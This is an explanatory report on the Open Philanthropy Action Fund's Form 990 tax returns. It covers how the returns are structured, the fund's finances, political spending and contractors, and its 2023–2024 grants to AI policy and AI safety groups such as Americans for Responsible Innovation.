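# The Form 990 tax returns of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the AI advocacy money they disclose

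## The Action Fund and how to read its tax returns

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund is an American nonprofit organisation that funds public policy work, including lobbying. It belongs to a network of philanthropic organisations that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is now called Coefficient Giving. The network's main funders are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The Action Fund has supported campaigns on housing, criminal justice, farm animals and malnutrition, and in 2023 and 2024 it also gave money to several groups that work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Each year it reports its spending on Form 990, a publicly available return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

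### The organisation and its network

The Action Fund dates from 2016 and is legally domiciled in California. The IRS ruled on its tax exemption in August 2018, according to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an entry in a database for grant seekers. In its return for 2024, the fund describes its mission as studying and promoting "more effective giving for public policy, advocacy and social welfare purposes", according to the extracted version in Siviq's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*.

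That return lists five directors: Tuna, who is president; Moskovitz; Alexander Berger, chief executive of the Action Fund and of the wider network; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Divesh Makan, the secretary. The treasurer, Tom Van Loben Sels, is not on the board. None of the six was paid, and each worked between half an hour and two hours a week for the Action Fund, which had no employees. The return counts all five directors as independent, including Tuna and Moskovitz, who are married and supply most of the network's money. On Form 990, independence mainly concerns pay and business dealings with the organisation, so a large donor can meet the test.

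The fund's leadership has changed little. *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a page in the Nonprofit Explorer database run by the newsroom ProPublica, lists Karnofsky as sole chief from 2017 to 2020 and as co-chief with Berger from 2021 until July 2023, when Berger took over alone. Elie Hassenfeld, another GiveWell founder, sat on the board in 2017 and 2018.

GiveWell's people were there because the network began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's private foundation. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), for most of the organisation's history its employees had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders thought the two were one organisation.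 The leadership wanted a name that would signal its work with other donors.

Several legal entities pay the grants that this staff recommends. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Good Ventures, the public charity Coefficient Giving Advisors, donor-advised funds (accounts at a sponsoring charity whose donors advise on how to spend the money), and the Action Fund, now called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. Most of the staff work for two other entities, Coefficient Giving Research and Coefficient Giving LLC, which make no grants. Tuna, Moskovitz and Berger sit on both boards. Good Ventures had no employees shortly before the name change, and Open Philanthropy's *Governance* describes it as relying on the network's research and recommendations.

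A newspaper may report that "Open Philanthropy" funded a group when the cheque came from Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, and such a grant will not be on the Action Fund's return. The network's website has also become harder to search as a whole, because since November 2025 each programme has shown its own featured grants instead of sharing a single database.

### Why a funder needs a 501(c)(4)

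The network keeps a separate entity for policy work because US tax law limits what charities may do in politics. Charities are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(3) with broad public support is a public charity, while one with few donors is a private foundation, as Good Ventures is. The Action Fund is a social welfare organisation, exempt under section 501(c)(4), and its donors cannot deduct their gifts.

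The rules depend on what counts as lobbying. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a legal guide for the US Congress, defines lobbying as contacting legislators about legislation, urging the public to contact them, or advocating for or against a law. The definition generally excludes nonpartisan research, as well as discussion of broad social issues that doesn't address specific legislation. A private foundation can therefore fund a good deal of think-tank work on AI without trouble, but it runs into difficulty when the work includes asking a legislator to vote for a bill. The IRS may also treat a contribution to a group that lobbies as lobbying by the donor.

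| | Private foundation | Public charity | 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 20% tax on the money spent, and a further 100% if the foundation does not correct the spending in time | Allowed within limits | No limit, provided that it serves the organisation's purpose |
| Election campaigns | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as the primary activity |
| Deduction for donors | Yes | Yes | Generally no |

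The IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations* describes the tax on private foundations' lobbying spending as "so significant that it generally acts as a lobbying prohibition". Managers who knowingly approve such spending can owe tax on it themselves.

Public charities may do more lobbying. Most of them can choose a numerical limit called the expenditure test. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the allowance as 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million a year may therefore spend $650,000 on lobbying, and it pays a 25% tax on any excess. Only a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public. A charity reaches the ceiling when it spends $17 million a year.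 The Action Fund spent $58.6 million in 2024, so if it had been a public charity under this test, its allowance would have been $1 million, less than 2% of its budget. Charities that do not choose the test must not let lobbying become a "substantial part" of their activities. That phrase has no fixed numerical definition, though Chung notes that courts have accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of expenditure.

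These calculations don't apply to a 501(c)(4), which the IRS allows to lobby as its primary activity, so long as the legislation relates to its programmes. The Action Fund lobbies largely through other people. Its 2024 return describes grantees and contractors who may carry out research, public education and "direct or grassroots lobbying". It first hired lobbyists directly in 2021, to work on pandemic prevention funding and rapid COVID-19 tests, according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund (OPAF)*. InfluenceWatch is a conservative watchdog site, and its details need checking, since the same page attributes a 2015 grant to the Action Fund, which didn't exist until 2016.

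The IRS bans every 501(c)(3) from intervening in political campaigns, and a charity can lose its tax exemption for any breach. A 501(c)(4) may support candidates as a secondary activity, but it owes a 21% tax on its political spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller. On its return for 2024, the Action Fund reported $1.2 million of political spending and more than $3 million of investment income, so the tax applied to the spending and came to $251,979.

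The lost deduction costs most donors money. Chung observes that an organisation that could qualify as either type will generally choose based on whether it values deductible gifts or political activity more. A network that has both types can make each grant through the entity whose rules fit the work.

### What the form and its schedules report

The main part of Form 990 gives the year's totals for revenue, expenses, assets and debts. It also lists the directors and officers with their pay, and the five highest-paid contractors. Lettered attachments called schedules give the details, and four of them relate to the Action Fund's policy money.

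Schedule B covers contributions that are generally $5,000 or more from one source. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has had to report only the amounts to the IRS, but it must keep the contributors' names in its own records. The public copy of the Action Fund's Schedule B replaces every entry, including the amounts, with the word "restricted".

An organisation uses Schedule C, *Political Campaign and Lobbying Activities*, to describe its part in political campaigns, state how much it spent on them and list the political organisations it paid. A charity must also report its lobbying there, but on lobbying a 501(c)(4) such as the Action Fund answers only questions about whether its members can deduct their dues. The schedule therefore does not give a total for the Action Fund's lobbying.

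Schedule F reports activity outside the United States by region, and separates grantmaking from services that the organisation runs or buys itself. One column counts employees, agents and independent contractors together. On the 2024 return it adds up to 17, which Siviq presents as the number of employees, although the main form reports none.

The AI grants are on Schedule I, which covers grants to organisations and governments in the United States. Each line gives a recipient's name, address, tax number and tax status, along with the amount and purpose of the grant. The purpose is usually a few words, often only "general support". A recipient can appear on more than one line, so finding the total it received in a year requires checking the whole list and adding up its grants. The 2024 schedule, for example, has 29 lines for 28 recipients because the Digital Harbor Foundation, a Baltimore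 charity, appears twice.

### Finding a return and dating it

The quickest way to find a return is through ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, which is free. Searching by the tax number, 81-2644663, is safer than searching by name, because the number stayed the same when the organisation changed its name. The organisation's page shows totals and officers' names for every year from 2016 to 2024, newest first, but not grants. Those are listed in Schedule I of the full filing, which is linked beside each year's figures. ProPublica warns that its figures may not reflect an amended return, and that two download links for one year may mean that the organisation filed again.

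Checking the filing itself is worthwhile because sites that extract the data can mix them up. Siviq's table of contractors lists a Washington address for Kurzgesagt, a German video studio, but the raw data lower on the same page place it in Munich. Its table of grants labels Gryphon Scientific LLC, a company, and Mary Ann Liebert Inc, a publisher, as 501(c)(4) organisations. The names, amounts and purposes in that table agree with those in other databases, so the site seems to match some columns to the wrong rows.

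The dates are the easiest part to misread, because each return covers one calendar year and the Action Fund files it the following November. Cause IQ's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an entry in a commercial database of nonprofits, records that the IRS received the returns for tax years 2021, 2022 and 2023 on 15 November of the following year. The treasurer signed the return for tax year 2024 on 16 November 2025. The network announced its new name two days later, so the most recent public return still carries the old name.

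Some databases label grants by a year close to the filing year. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists grants from tax year 2024 under "2025" and those from tax year 2023 under "2024", while Grantable uses the tax year. For 2024, Kindora therefore lists $11.5 million to the Action Fund's largest grantee, the Accountable Justice Action Fund, and Grantable lists $6.4 million. Both amounts are correct, but the first is for tax year 2023 and the second for tax year 2024. A reader who took one figure from each site could miss a grant or count one twice. Readers can avoid this by checking the tax year printed at the top of every return. Both sites also wrongly cite a Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, which the Action Fund does not file.

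The return for tax year 2025 was due in mid-November 2026, and no public copy had appeared by 6 December. A gap of that length is normal. Cause IQ posted the figures for tax year 2022 on 22 January 2024 and those for tax year 2023 on 9 February 2025, each two to three months after the IRS received the return. If that pattern holds, the figures for 2025 should appear in early 2027. Readers don't have to wait for a database, because the law requires both the organisation and the IRS to make a filed return available to the public.

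## Where the money comes from and how it is spent

The Action Fund's nine public returns cover tax years 2016 to 2024. Over that period it took in $355.9 million and recorded $348.1 million in expenses. Donors supplied 98% of the income, and the rest was interest and gains on investments. The table uses figures from ProPublica.

| Tax year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
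| 2016 | $55,118,703 | $4,975,562 | $50,143,141 |
| 2017 | $370,483 | $11,152,941 | $39,360,683 |
| 2018 | $5,458,622 | $12,011,833 | $32,807,472 |
| 2019 | $1,971,777 | $24,120,247 | $10,659,002 |
| 2020 | $16,397,082 | $15,048,000 | $12,017,890 |
| 2021 | $63,966,410 | $89,321,231 | −$13,336,931 |
| 2022 | $50,098,558 | $55,283,198 | −$18,521,571 |
| 2023 | $79,334,487 | $77,508,932 | −$16,696,016 |
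| 2024 | $83,192,444 | $58,649,459 | $7,846,969 |

The fund began with $55.2 million in contributions in 2016. From 2017 to 2019 it received only $6.2 million from donors and spent $47.3 million, which reduced its net assets to $10.7 million. Donors gave another $16 million in 2020. From 2021 to 2024, its revenue was between $50 million and $83 million a year. Those four years account for more than three quarters of its total revenue and of its total spending.

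### Why net assets fell below zero

From 2021 to 2023 the Action Fund owed more than it owned because of accrual accounting, under which an organisation records an expense when it takes on an obligation, even if it pays later. If the fund promises a group $3 million over three years, with no conditions, it records the full $3 million as an expense in the first year. If it pays $1 million that year, it records the other $2 million as a debt called grants payable. Later payments reduce that debt and don't count as new expenses.

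At the end of 2022 the fund owed its grantees $47.5 million and had total assets of $32 million, according to Intellispect's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an extract of that year's return. It had recorded no donor pledges to offset the debt. But $29.2 million of its assets were in cash and savings, and donors gave it $77.7 million the following year, so it was not short of money. The fund was promising grants before it had the money to cover them, presumably because it expected its donors to keep giving.

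This rule also accounts for much of the fund's record expenses in 2021. Its liabilities rose from $3.5 million to $54.1 million that year, so more than half of the $89.3 million in recorded spending was still unpaid in December. One large climate grant may be the reason. Impala, a database for fundraisers, lists $49.8 million in grants from the fund to Breakthrough Energy Action, a clean-energy advocacy group, but gives no dates. The fund's grants to the group for 2022 to 2024 total only $1.8 million. If most of the remaining $48 million was a single grant, it must date from 2021, because the fund's expenses had never passed $25 million before then.

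In 2024 the opposite happened, and the fund paid off old grant commitments faster than it made new ones. It recorded $37.4 million in grants, but grants payable fell by $13.8 million, so it must have paid grantees about $51 million. Total expenses fell by 24% from 2023, which overstates how much the fund cut back. Cash payments, estimated from revenue and the change in cash balances, fell by less than 10%, from about $79 million to about $72 million.

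The grants named on Schedule I for 2024 add up to $16.8 million, within 1% of the matching expense line, which suggests that the list also shows promises rather than payments. Cause IQ puts the equivalent total for 2023 at $34.4 million. Much of the drop comes from a few groups whose grants shrank sharply. According to Kindora, the amounts listed for two housing groups fell from $2,977,361 to $22,639 for California YIMBY and from $1,966,904 to $33,096 for Open New York.

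These small, uneven sums are probably accounting adjustments to earlier grants, not new ones. Under US accounting rules, an organisation generally records a long-term promise at its present value, which is slightly less than the amount it will pay, and adds the difference to its expenses over the following years. The return does not confirm this, but it would explain why a large entry is followed by a tiny one. A group whose grant seems to disappear the next year may therefore still be receiving money.

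Private foundations file a form with a separate column for cash payments, which makes the gap easier to see. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation recorded $369.4 million in grants and paid $320.9 million, according to its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*. Form 990 has no such column, so a reader has to work out the Action Fund's payments from the balance sheet.

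### The 2024 gift of securities

The Action Fund received $79,303,354 from donors in 2024, all of it in publicly traded securities, which the fund reported as one contribution on its return. Siviq's extract shows that the fund sold them for $79,997,344, a gain of $693,990, or 0.9%. At the end of the year, it held no shares, and 97% of its assets were cash and savings. The small gain suggests that the fund sold the securities quickly, although the gain would also have been small if the share price had held steady.

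The fund handled its 2022 income in much the same way. All $48.8 million in contributions that year were non-cash, and the fund gained $978,223 from selling assets and had no securities left in December.

The public return identifies neither the securities nor the donor. The obvious candidates are Tuna and Moskovitz. Before changing its name, Open Philanthropy said that the couple funded most of its grants and covered its operating costs. Moskovitz's fortune comes from shares in companies he co-founded, and probably few of the network's other donors could give $79 million at once.

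Two further points make a personal gift more likely than one from Good Ventures. The form has a separate line for gifts from related organisations, such as those under common control, but the Action Fund left it empty in 2024 and put the whole gift under "all other contributions". Good Ventures would probably count as related, since Tuna, Moskovitz and Makan, who make up a majority of the Action Fund's board, were all directors of the foundation in the year to June 2023. A private foundation would also face the tax on lobbying if it gave unrestricted money to an organisation that lobbies.

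The couple certainly finance the foundation on a much larger scale. Good Ventures took in $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023, and its return lists Tuna and Moskovitz as the managers who have given more than 2% of its total contributions. The foundation also sold $2 billion of publicly traded securities for more than eight times their recorded cost, as one would expect of shares a founder had held for a long time.

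The Action Fund's money probably comes mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz, but the returns do not establish that the couple made the 2024 gift of $79.3 million in securities. The network advises a wide range of donors and has been trying to attract more, so another wealthy person could have made it.

### How the fund spent its money in 2024

Grants made up 64% of the Action Fund's expenses in 2024, and almost all the rest went to contractors.

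| Expense in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to foreign recipients | $18,783,122 | 32% |
| Grants to US organisations | $16,720,691 | 29% |
| Grant administration | $11,891,000 | 20% |
| Project consulting | $8,794,283 | 15% |
| Grants to US individuals | $1,855,683 | 3% |
| Everything else | $604,680 | 1% |
| **Total** | **$58,649,459** | **100%** |

"Everything else" includes $251,979 in tax on political spending and $264,296 that the return labels only as grantee project and tax expenses. Legal fees, accounting, insurance and office costs totalled less than $90,000. The fund's audited accounts also record $452,757 in donated services and facilities, which Form 990 leaves out of revenue and expenses. These donations help explain how the fund, which has no employees, can have such low overheads.

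Four recipients received 81% of the money in the named US grants. The largest grant, $6.4 million, went to the Accountable Justice Action Fund, which works on criminal justice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, came second with $2.9 million, followed by the Plant Based Foods Association with $2.5 million and a campaign against alcohol harm in poorer countries with $1.7 million. AI policy was a significant cause for the fund in 2024, but most of its domestic money went to other causes.

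The foreign grants are harder to assign to causes because the return lists recipients' regions but not their names. Europe accounted for $14.8 million of the $19.1 million that the fund reported for grantmaking abroad, a figure that includes some consulting. Some of the money went to individuals, including 78 people outside the United States who received a total of $1.4 million. Kindora's page wrongly states that the fund does not support individuals.

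### The contractors

The return names the five contractors that received the most. Three of them were also in the top five in 2022.

| Contractor | Location | Service | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic Services Corp | Palo Alto | Grant administration | $3,100,000 | $12,501,000 |
| Kurzgesagt | Munich | Videography and translation | $1,119,720 | $2,426,763 |
| Aqueduct Advisors | New Delhi | Project consulting | $1,234,338 | $1,357,831 |
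| Asar Social Impact Advisors | Bengaluru | Project consulting | Not in top five | $711,550 |
| Kyle House Group | Washington | Project consulting | Not in top five | $637,500 |

Philanthropic Services Corp shares a Palo Alto street address with the Action Fund and Good Ventures. The Action Fund paid it $14.5 million in 2023, nearly five times as much as in 2022, according to Siviq's *Philanthropic Services Corp*. Good Ventures paid it $14.4 million for grant administration in the year to June 2023, and the network's research organisation paid it smaller sums. The company therefore seems to provide services to the whole network, though these returns do not show who owns it or why the Action Fund's bill rose so much.

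The sum in the table is $610,000 more than the 2024 expense for grant administration. The difference may be due to timing, because an organisation can pay a contractor in one year for work done in another. By either figure, the fund spent about a third as much on administering grants as on the grants. That ratio is hard to judge because the company was also handling payments on grants promised in earlier years, and its fee may cover choosing grants as well as paying them.

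No contract on the list is known to concern AI. Kurzgesagt makes animated videos on many subjects, and the description "videography/translation" does not identify which ones the fund paid for. Kyle House Group is a lobbying firm. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying disclosures, reports that two recent filings on the firm's work for the Action Fund give no area of interest. Legis1 also mentions the fund's support for doctoral students in AI, but that does not show what the lobbyists worked on. Part of the fee to Philanthropic Services Corp presumably paid for handling AI grants, but the amount cannot be calculated from the return.

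Some of the contracts that the return does not itemise could also be for AI work. Nine of the fourteen contractors that received more than $100,000 each in 2024 are unnamed. The four named contractors other than Philanthropic Services Corp received $5.1 million, which leaves more than $3 million of the consulting expense with no named recipient.

### Political spending and the tax on it

The Action Fund reported $1.2 million of political spending for 2024, about 2% of its expenses. It gave all of this money to other organisations and ran no campaign activity of its own. On Schedule C, the fund wrote that some of its grants support political activity, including "the election of public officials who express policy positions consistent with" its mission.

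The 21% tax on such spending comes from section 527(f) of the tax code, which allows a deduction of $100. For 2024 the calculation is:

21% × ($1,200,000 − $100) = $251,979

This is exactly the liability on the fund's balance sheet at the end of 2024. The same calculation in reverse gives estimates of political spending in earlier years. Other liabilities were $314,979 at the end of 2023, which implies spending of $1,500,000 that year, and $209,979 at the end of 2022, which implies $1,000,000. Investment income, including gains on sales, exceeded the implied political spending in both years, so the tax would have applied to the spending.

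Both results are round numbers, so the liabilities are unlikely to have been for something else. The results are still calculations, so anyone quoting them should first check the amounts on Schedule C of the 2022 and 2023 returns.

Schedule C for 2024 does not name the recipients of the $1.2 million. The form has a section for naming political organisations covered by section 527, such as political action committees (PACs), and the fund listed none. It may have given the money to other 501(c)(4) organisations that do some election work, which would match its description of the payments as grants. The grant purposes on Schedule I don't show whether it did, because none of them mentions elections. The return also doesn't show whether the political spending was connected with AI.

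The fund's earlier political grants mostly concerned criminal justice. InfluenceWatch lists grants of $2 million to Real Justice PAC in 2018 and 2019, and $100,000 to the Texas Organizing Project PAC in 2020. Los Angeles County's *Campaign Finance Reports* include 2020 and 2021 filings by the Action Fund in support of a local ballot measure on jail reform. Federal tax law generally treats campaigning on ballot measures as lobbying, so a 501(c)(4) can spend money on it without owing the section 527(f) tax.

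## The AI grants that the returns list

The Action Fund's Schedule I for tax year 2024 lists seven grants to groups working on AI, totaling $3,800,223. They made up 23% of the US grants on the schedule and 10% of all the fund's grants that year, including those to individuals and foreign recipients. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) received 78% of the AI money. The 2023 schedule lists at least eight AI grants, but they are smaller and total about $1.8 million.

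### Which grants count

These totals include a grant if its stated purpose concerns AI or if its recipient works mainly on AI. Searching the 2024 schedule only for purposes that mention AI would find three grants worth $241,495, but would miss the "general support" grants to ARI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

The rule also counts only some of the grants to certain recipients. It includes the $400,000 that the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science policy group, received for AI policy in 2023, but not the $611,000 the group received for immigration policy. It includes a grant for a cybersecurity bootcamp because the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which ran the bootcamp, works on AI safety.

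| Tax year | Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | General support | $2,948,728 |
| 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI | General support | $400,000 |
| 2024 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Bootcamp on cybersecurity | $180,000 |
| 2024 | Players Philanthropy Fund | Policy research related to AI in the EU and Latin America | $110,000 |
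| 2024 | Future Tech Insights | Improving public understanding of AI safety | $100,000 |
| 2024 | Ashgro | AI safety community-building work | $31,495 |
| 2024 | Virtue AI | Prizes at the NeurIPS 2024 CLAS | $30,000 |
| **2024** | **Total** | | **$3,800,223** |
| 2023 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | AI safety community-building work | $404,546 |
| 2023 | Federation of American Scientists | Policy change addressing the challenges with advancements in AI | $400,000 |
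| 2023 | IFP Action | AI policy | $341,660 |
| 2023 | Leap Laboratories | Research to advance AI safety | $230,000 |
| 2023 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | AI alignment bootcamp programs | $173,400 |
| 2023 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | AI alignment research program | $146,200 |
| 2023 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | AI safety university group organizers workshop | $38,220 |
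| 2023 | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | University organizing | $33,620 |
| **2023** | **Total of known AI grants** | | **$1,767,646** |
| 2022 | Apart Research | Alignment hackathon events | $89,000 |
| 2022 | AI safety group at UCLA | Research and movement-building in AI safety | $24,978 |

The 2024 figures come from Siviq. For 2023, Kindora lists only the 21 largest grants, and four smaller ones appear in Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a page on the money that group has received.

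The fund was already giving to AI safety groups in 2022, when two of them were among its 31 recipients that Intellispect shows. Intellispect shows only the first six in alphabetical order, and it misprints the UCLA group's name as "AL Safety Corporation", so a search for "AI" could miss it. The recipients that InfluenceWatch names for 2018 worked mainly on criminal justice and housing, and none is an AI group. Finding any AI grants in the years between, or among the other 25 recipients in 2022, requires the full filings, which ProPublica links to.

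### How far the total depends on the rule

The largest doubtful case is a 2023 grant of $1.2 million to IFP Action for "development and research on various public policies". IFP Action is the advocacy affiliate of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on AI, immigration, science funding and other subjects. The stated purpose does not show how much of the grant was for AI. Two other recipients are harder to classify: the Global Challenges Project, which has run student workshops on catastrophic risks including AI, and the UK Day One Project, a British science and technology policy project that received its money through the Digital Harbor Foundation.

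| What the total includes | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI grants under the rule above | $1,767,646 (5%) | $3,800,223 (23%) |
| Also IFP Action's general grant | $2,967,646 (8%) | $3,800,223 (23%) |
| Also the Global Challenges Project and UK Day One | $3,167,646 (9%) | $4,046,941 (24%) |

The percentages are shares of the US grants on Schedule I. The 2023 total of $35.7 million is an estimate based on the 52.9% fall from 2023 to 2024 that Grantable reports. Cause IQ gives $34.4 million, which is too low. That figure covers 29 grants, while Grantable counts 38, and the 25 grants that can be identified already add up to $34.5 million.

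That leaves 13 unidentified grants, each under $199,000 and together worth about $1.2 million. If all of them were for AI, the 2023 total under the main rule would be about $3 million, still less than in 2024. If IFP Action's general grant also counted, the 2023 total could reach $4.2 million, more than the 2024 total. The known AI grants rose in 2024 with or without IFP Action's general grant, and the rise would disappear only if most of that grant and most of the money in the 13 unidentified grants were for AI.

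ARI accounts for all of that rise. Without it, the known AI grants fell from $1.8 million to $851,495. The type of work also changed. In 2023, about 42% of the known AI money was for policy, and most of the rest supported training and student groups. In 2024, the grants to ARI and GovAI and the research on the EU and Latin America made up 91% of the total.

### AI beside the other causes

In 2024 AI was the second-largest cause on the schedule, after criminal justice, which received 38% of the money through a single grant. Farm animals and plant-based food received 21%, and global health and foreign aid received 12%. In 2023 AI received much less than criminal justice, global health or housing.

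The next table lists every other grant on the 2024 schedule and every other identified grant from 2023. It combines grants to the same recipient for the same cause. A dash under 2023 means only that the recipient had no grant among those identified.

| Recipient | Cause | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Justice Action Fund | Criminal justice | $11,500,000 | $6,400,000 |
| Malnutrition Advocacy Fund | Global health | $7,734,777 | $163,083 |
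| Vital Strategies Action Fund | Alcohol policy | $1,500,000 | $1,740,378 |
| California YIMBY | Housing | $2,977,361 | $22,639 |
| Plant Based Foods Association | Plant-based food | – | $2,500,000 |
| Open New York | Housing | $1,966,904 | $33,096 |
| Economic Innovation Group | Immigration | $1,223,935 | – |
| Competitive Markets Action | Farm policy | $580,000 | $629,000 |
| IFP Action | Various public policies | $1,200,000 | – |
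| 1Day Sooner Action Project | Health research | $1,000,000 | – |
| Breakthrough Energy Action | Clean energy | $592,469 | $404,409 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Immigration | $611,000 | – |
| Charak Foundation | COVID-19 drug trial | $604,000 | – |
| Abundant Housing MA | Housing | $595,667 | – |
| Greater Greater Washington | Housing | $248,362 | $9,338 |
| Digital Harbor Foundation | UK Day One Project | – | $246,718 |
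| Global Challenges Project | General support | $200,000 | – |
| Futurewise | Housing | $198,647 | – |
| Rethink Priorities | Insect welfare | – | $180,000 |
| YIMBY Action | Housing | – | $120,000 |
| Zeteo Tech | Biological threats | – | $108,785 |
| Farm Action Fund | Farm animal welfare | – | $106,800 |
| Center for Responsible Food Business | General support | – | $100,000 |
| Panorama Global | European aid policy | – | $75,000 |
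| Mary Ann Liebert | DNA synthesis screening | – | $50,400 |
| A World of Good Initiative | Animal welfare | – | $39,400 |
| Optic Forecasting | Student forecasting contests | – | $39,000 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Gene synthesis screening | – | $29,870 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Student organising | – | $17,000 |

Over a longer period, AI is a small part of the fund's giving. According to Impala, the fund has given the Accountable Justice Action Fund $64.5 million across all years, more than eleven times the known AI grants from 2023 and 2024 combined.

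The table also supports the earlier suggestion that some small grants are accounting adjustments. California YIMBY's two amounts add up to exactly $3,000,000, and Open New York's to exactly $2,000,000. These totals would be a remarkable coincidence if the 2024 amounts were new grants, but they make sense if the fund promised each group that sum in 2023 and recorded the discount in 2024.

Breakthrough Energy Action fits the same pattern over a longer period. Its amounts fell from $761,404 in 2022 to $592,469 and then $404,409, as they would if they were adjustments made while the fund paid off a large pledge. Impala's total for the group is $49.8 million, just short of a round $50 million.

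### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies for and promotes public policy on AI and other new technologies. According to its paper *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. ARI wants rules that protect the public while allowing innovation, and it works with both main US parties. Its work includes AI's present harms, national security and risks that may emerge later. Its ten stated principles include regulating according to risk, keeping America's lead, building expertise in government and preventing companies from capturing their regulators.

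Open Philanthropy, as the network was then called, announced a two-year, $3,000,000 grant to ARI for general support. The 2024 return lists $2,948,728, which is $51,272 (1.7%) less. Neither document includes a reason for the difference, but discounting for later payment would produce a gap of about this size.

Suppose that the fund paid ARI $1.5 million in 2024 and owed the other $1.5 million at the end of 2025. The return's figure would then value the second payment at $1,448,728, and the implied interest rate would be:

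($1,500,000 ÷ $1,448,728) − 1 = 3.5% a year

If the second payment was due in mid-October 2025, the rate would be about 4.5%. Short-term US interest rates ranged from roughly 4% to 5.5% during 2024, so either schedule is plausible.

If discounting explains the gap and the fund finished paying the grant in 2025, Schedule I of the 2025 return should show another $51,272 for ARI, apart from any new grant. If the last payment fell in 2026, that amount would be spread over two returns.

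Discounting cannot explain every difference between an announcement and a return. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $250,000 for Futurewise, a housing advocacy group in Washington State, in April 2023, but the Action Fund's return shows about a fifth less. That gap is too wide for a discount over a year or two, so another entity may have paid part of the grant. In another case, the amount on the return is higher. Open Philanthropy announced $284,629 for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's bootcamps and student research programme, while the two closest grants on the return total $319,600. The evidence that ARI's grant was discounted is therefore the size of its gap and the two housing grants that add up to round sums.

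ARI publishes a list of supporters without amounts. The organisations on it are:

- Coefficient Giving
- Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar
- Inclusive Abundance Action, an advocacy group

The individual donors are Brad and Julie Carson, Eric Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman. ARI introduces both groups with the word "including", so there may be other donors. It also mentions a recommendation from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. ARI lists the network's name instead of the Action Fund's.

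ARI says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. It also says it is "run fully independently of our donors", although its two founders are on the donor list.

The list alone is not enough to calculate what share of ARI's income came from the Action Fund. That also requires the revenue on ARI's own Form 990, ideally for both years the grant covers. Recipients generally record an unconditional promise as income when they receive it, so ARI's 2024 revenue may include money meant for 2025. Comparing the full $2.9 million with one year of ARI's spending would overstate its dependence on the fund.

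Organisations that employ registered lobbyists report their lobbying spending to Congress every quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Those figures would not show how much of ARI's lobbying the Action Fund paid for, because ARI can spend general support on anything within its mission.

### IFP Action

The Action Fund appears to have been IFP Action's only source of income in 2023. Cause IQ gives the group's revenue that year as $1,541,660, all from contributions. That is the sum of its two grants from the fund, $341,660 for AI policy and $1,200,000 for various policies. The AI grant was 22% of its income. These figures exclude the Institute for Progress, a separate organisation with other donors.

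IFP Action had received money from the fund before. Cause IQ recorded a $500,000 grant in January 2024, a few weeks after the IRS received the fund's 2022 return, so the grant probably belongs to 2022. Its purpose is unclear, and the AI totals exclude it.

The group is absent from the 2024 schedule, and Grantable's *IFP Action* lists revenue of only about $9,000 for what seems to be the same year. It may still have been spending money from 2023, since $1.2 million is a large sum for a group with no other recorded income. IFP Action has made grants of its own in Washington, so other organisations may have spent some of the money. As with ARI, figures for its lobbying costs would have to come from its reports to Congress.

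### GovAI and the smaller grantees

GovAI studies how governments and companies can manage the effects of advanced AI, and it trains researchers through fellowships. It began at the University of Oxford, but Schedule I lists its US corporation, with an address in New York, as the recipient. The $400,000 was for general support, so the return does not show whether it paid for research, training or contact with policymakers. The grant was modest by the network's standards, and Open Philanthropy's grants list includes a separate $2,537,600 to GovAI for "AI field building", which usually means attracting and training people to work on a subject. Neither figure shows GovAI's total budget or whether it lobbies.

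The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative received six grants worth $975,986 from the Action Fund over the two years, more than GovAI received. Most of its work is educational, and little of the money looks like spending on advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* describes support for outreach, teaching and student groups at Harvard and MIT. The 2023 bootcamps taught machine learning to people who wanted to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their designers intend.

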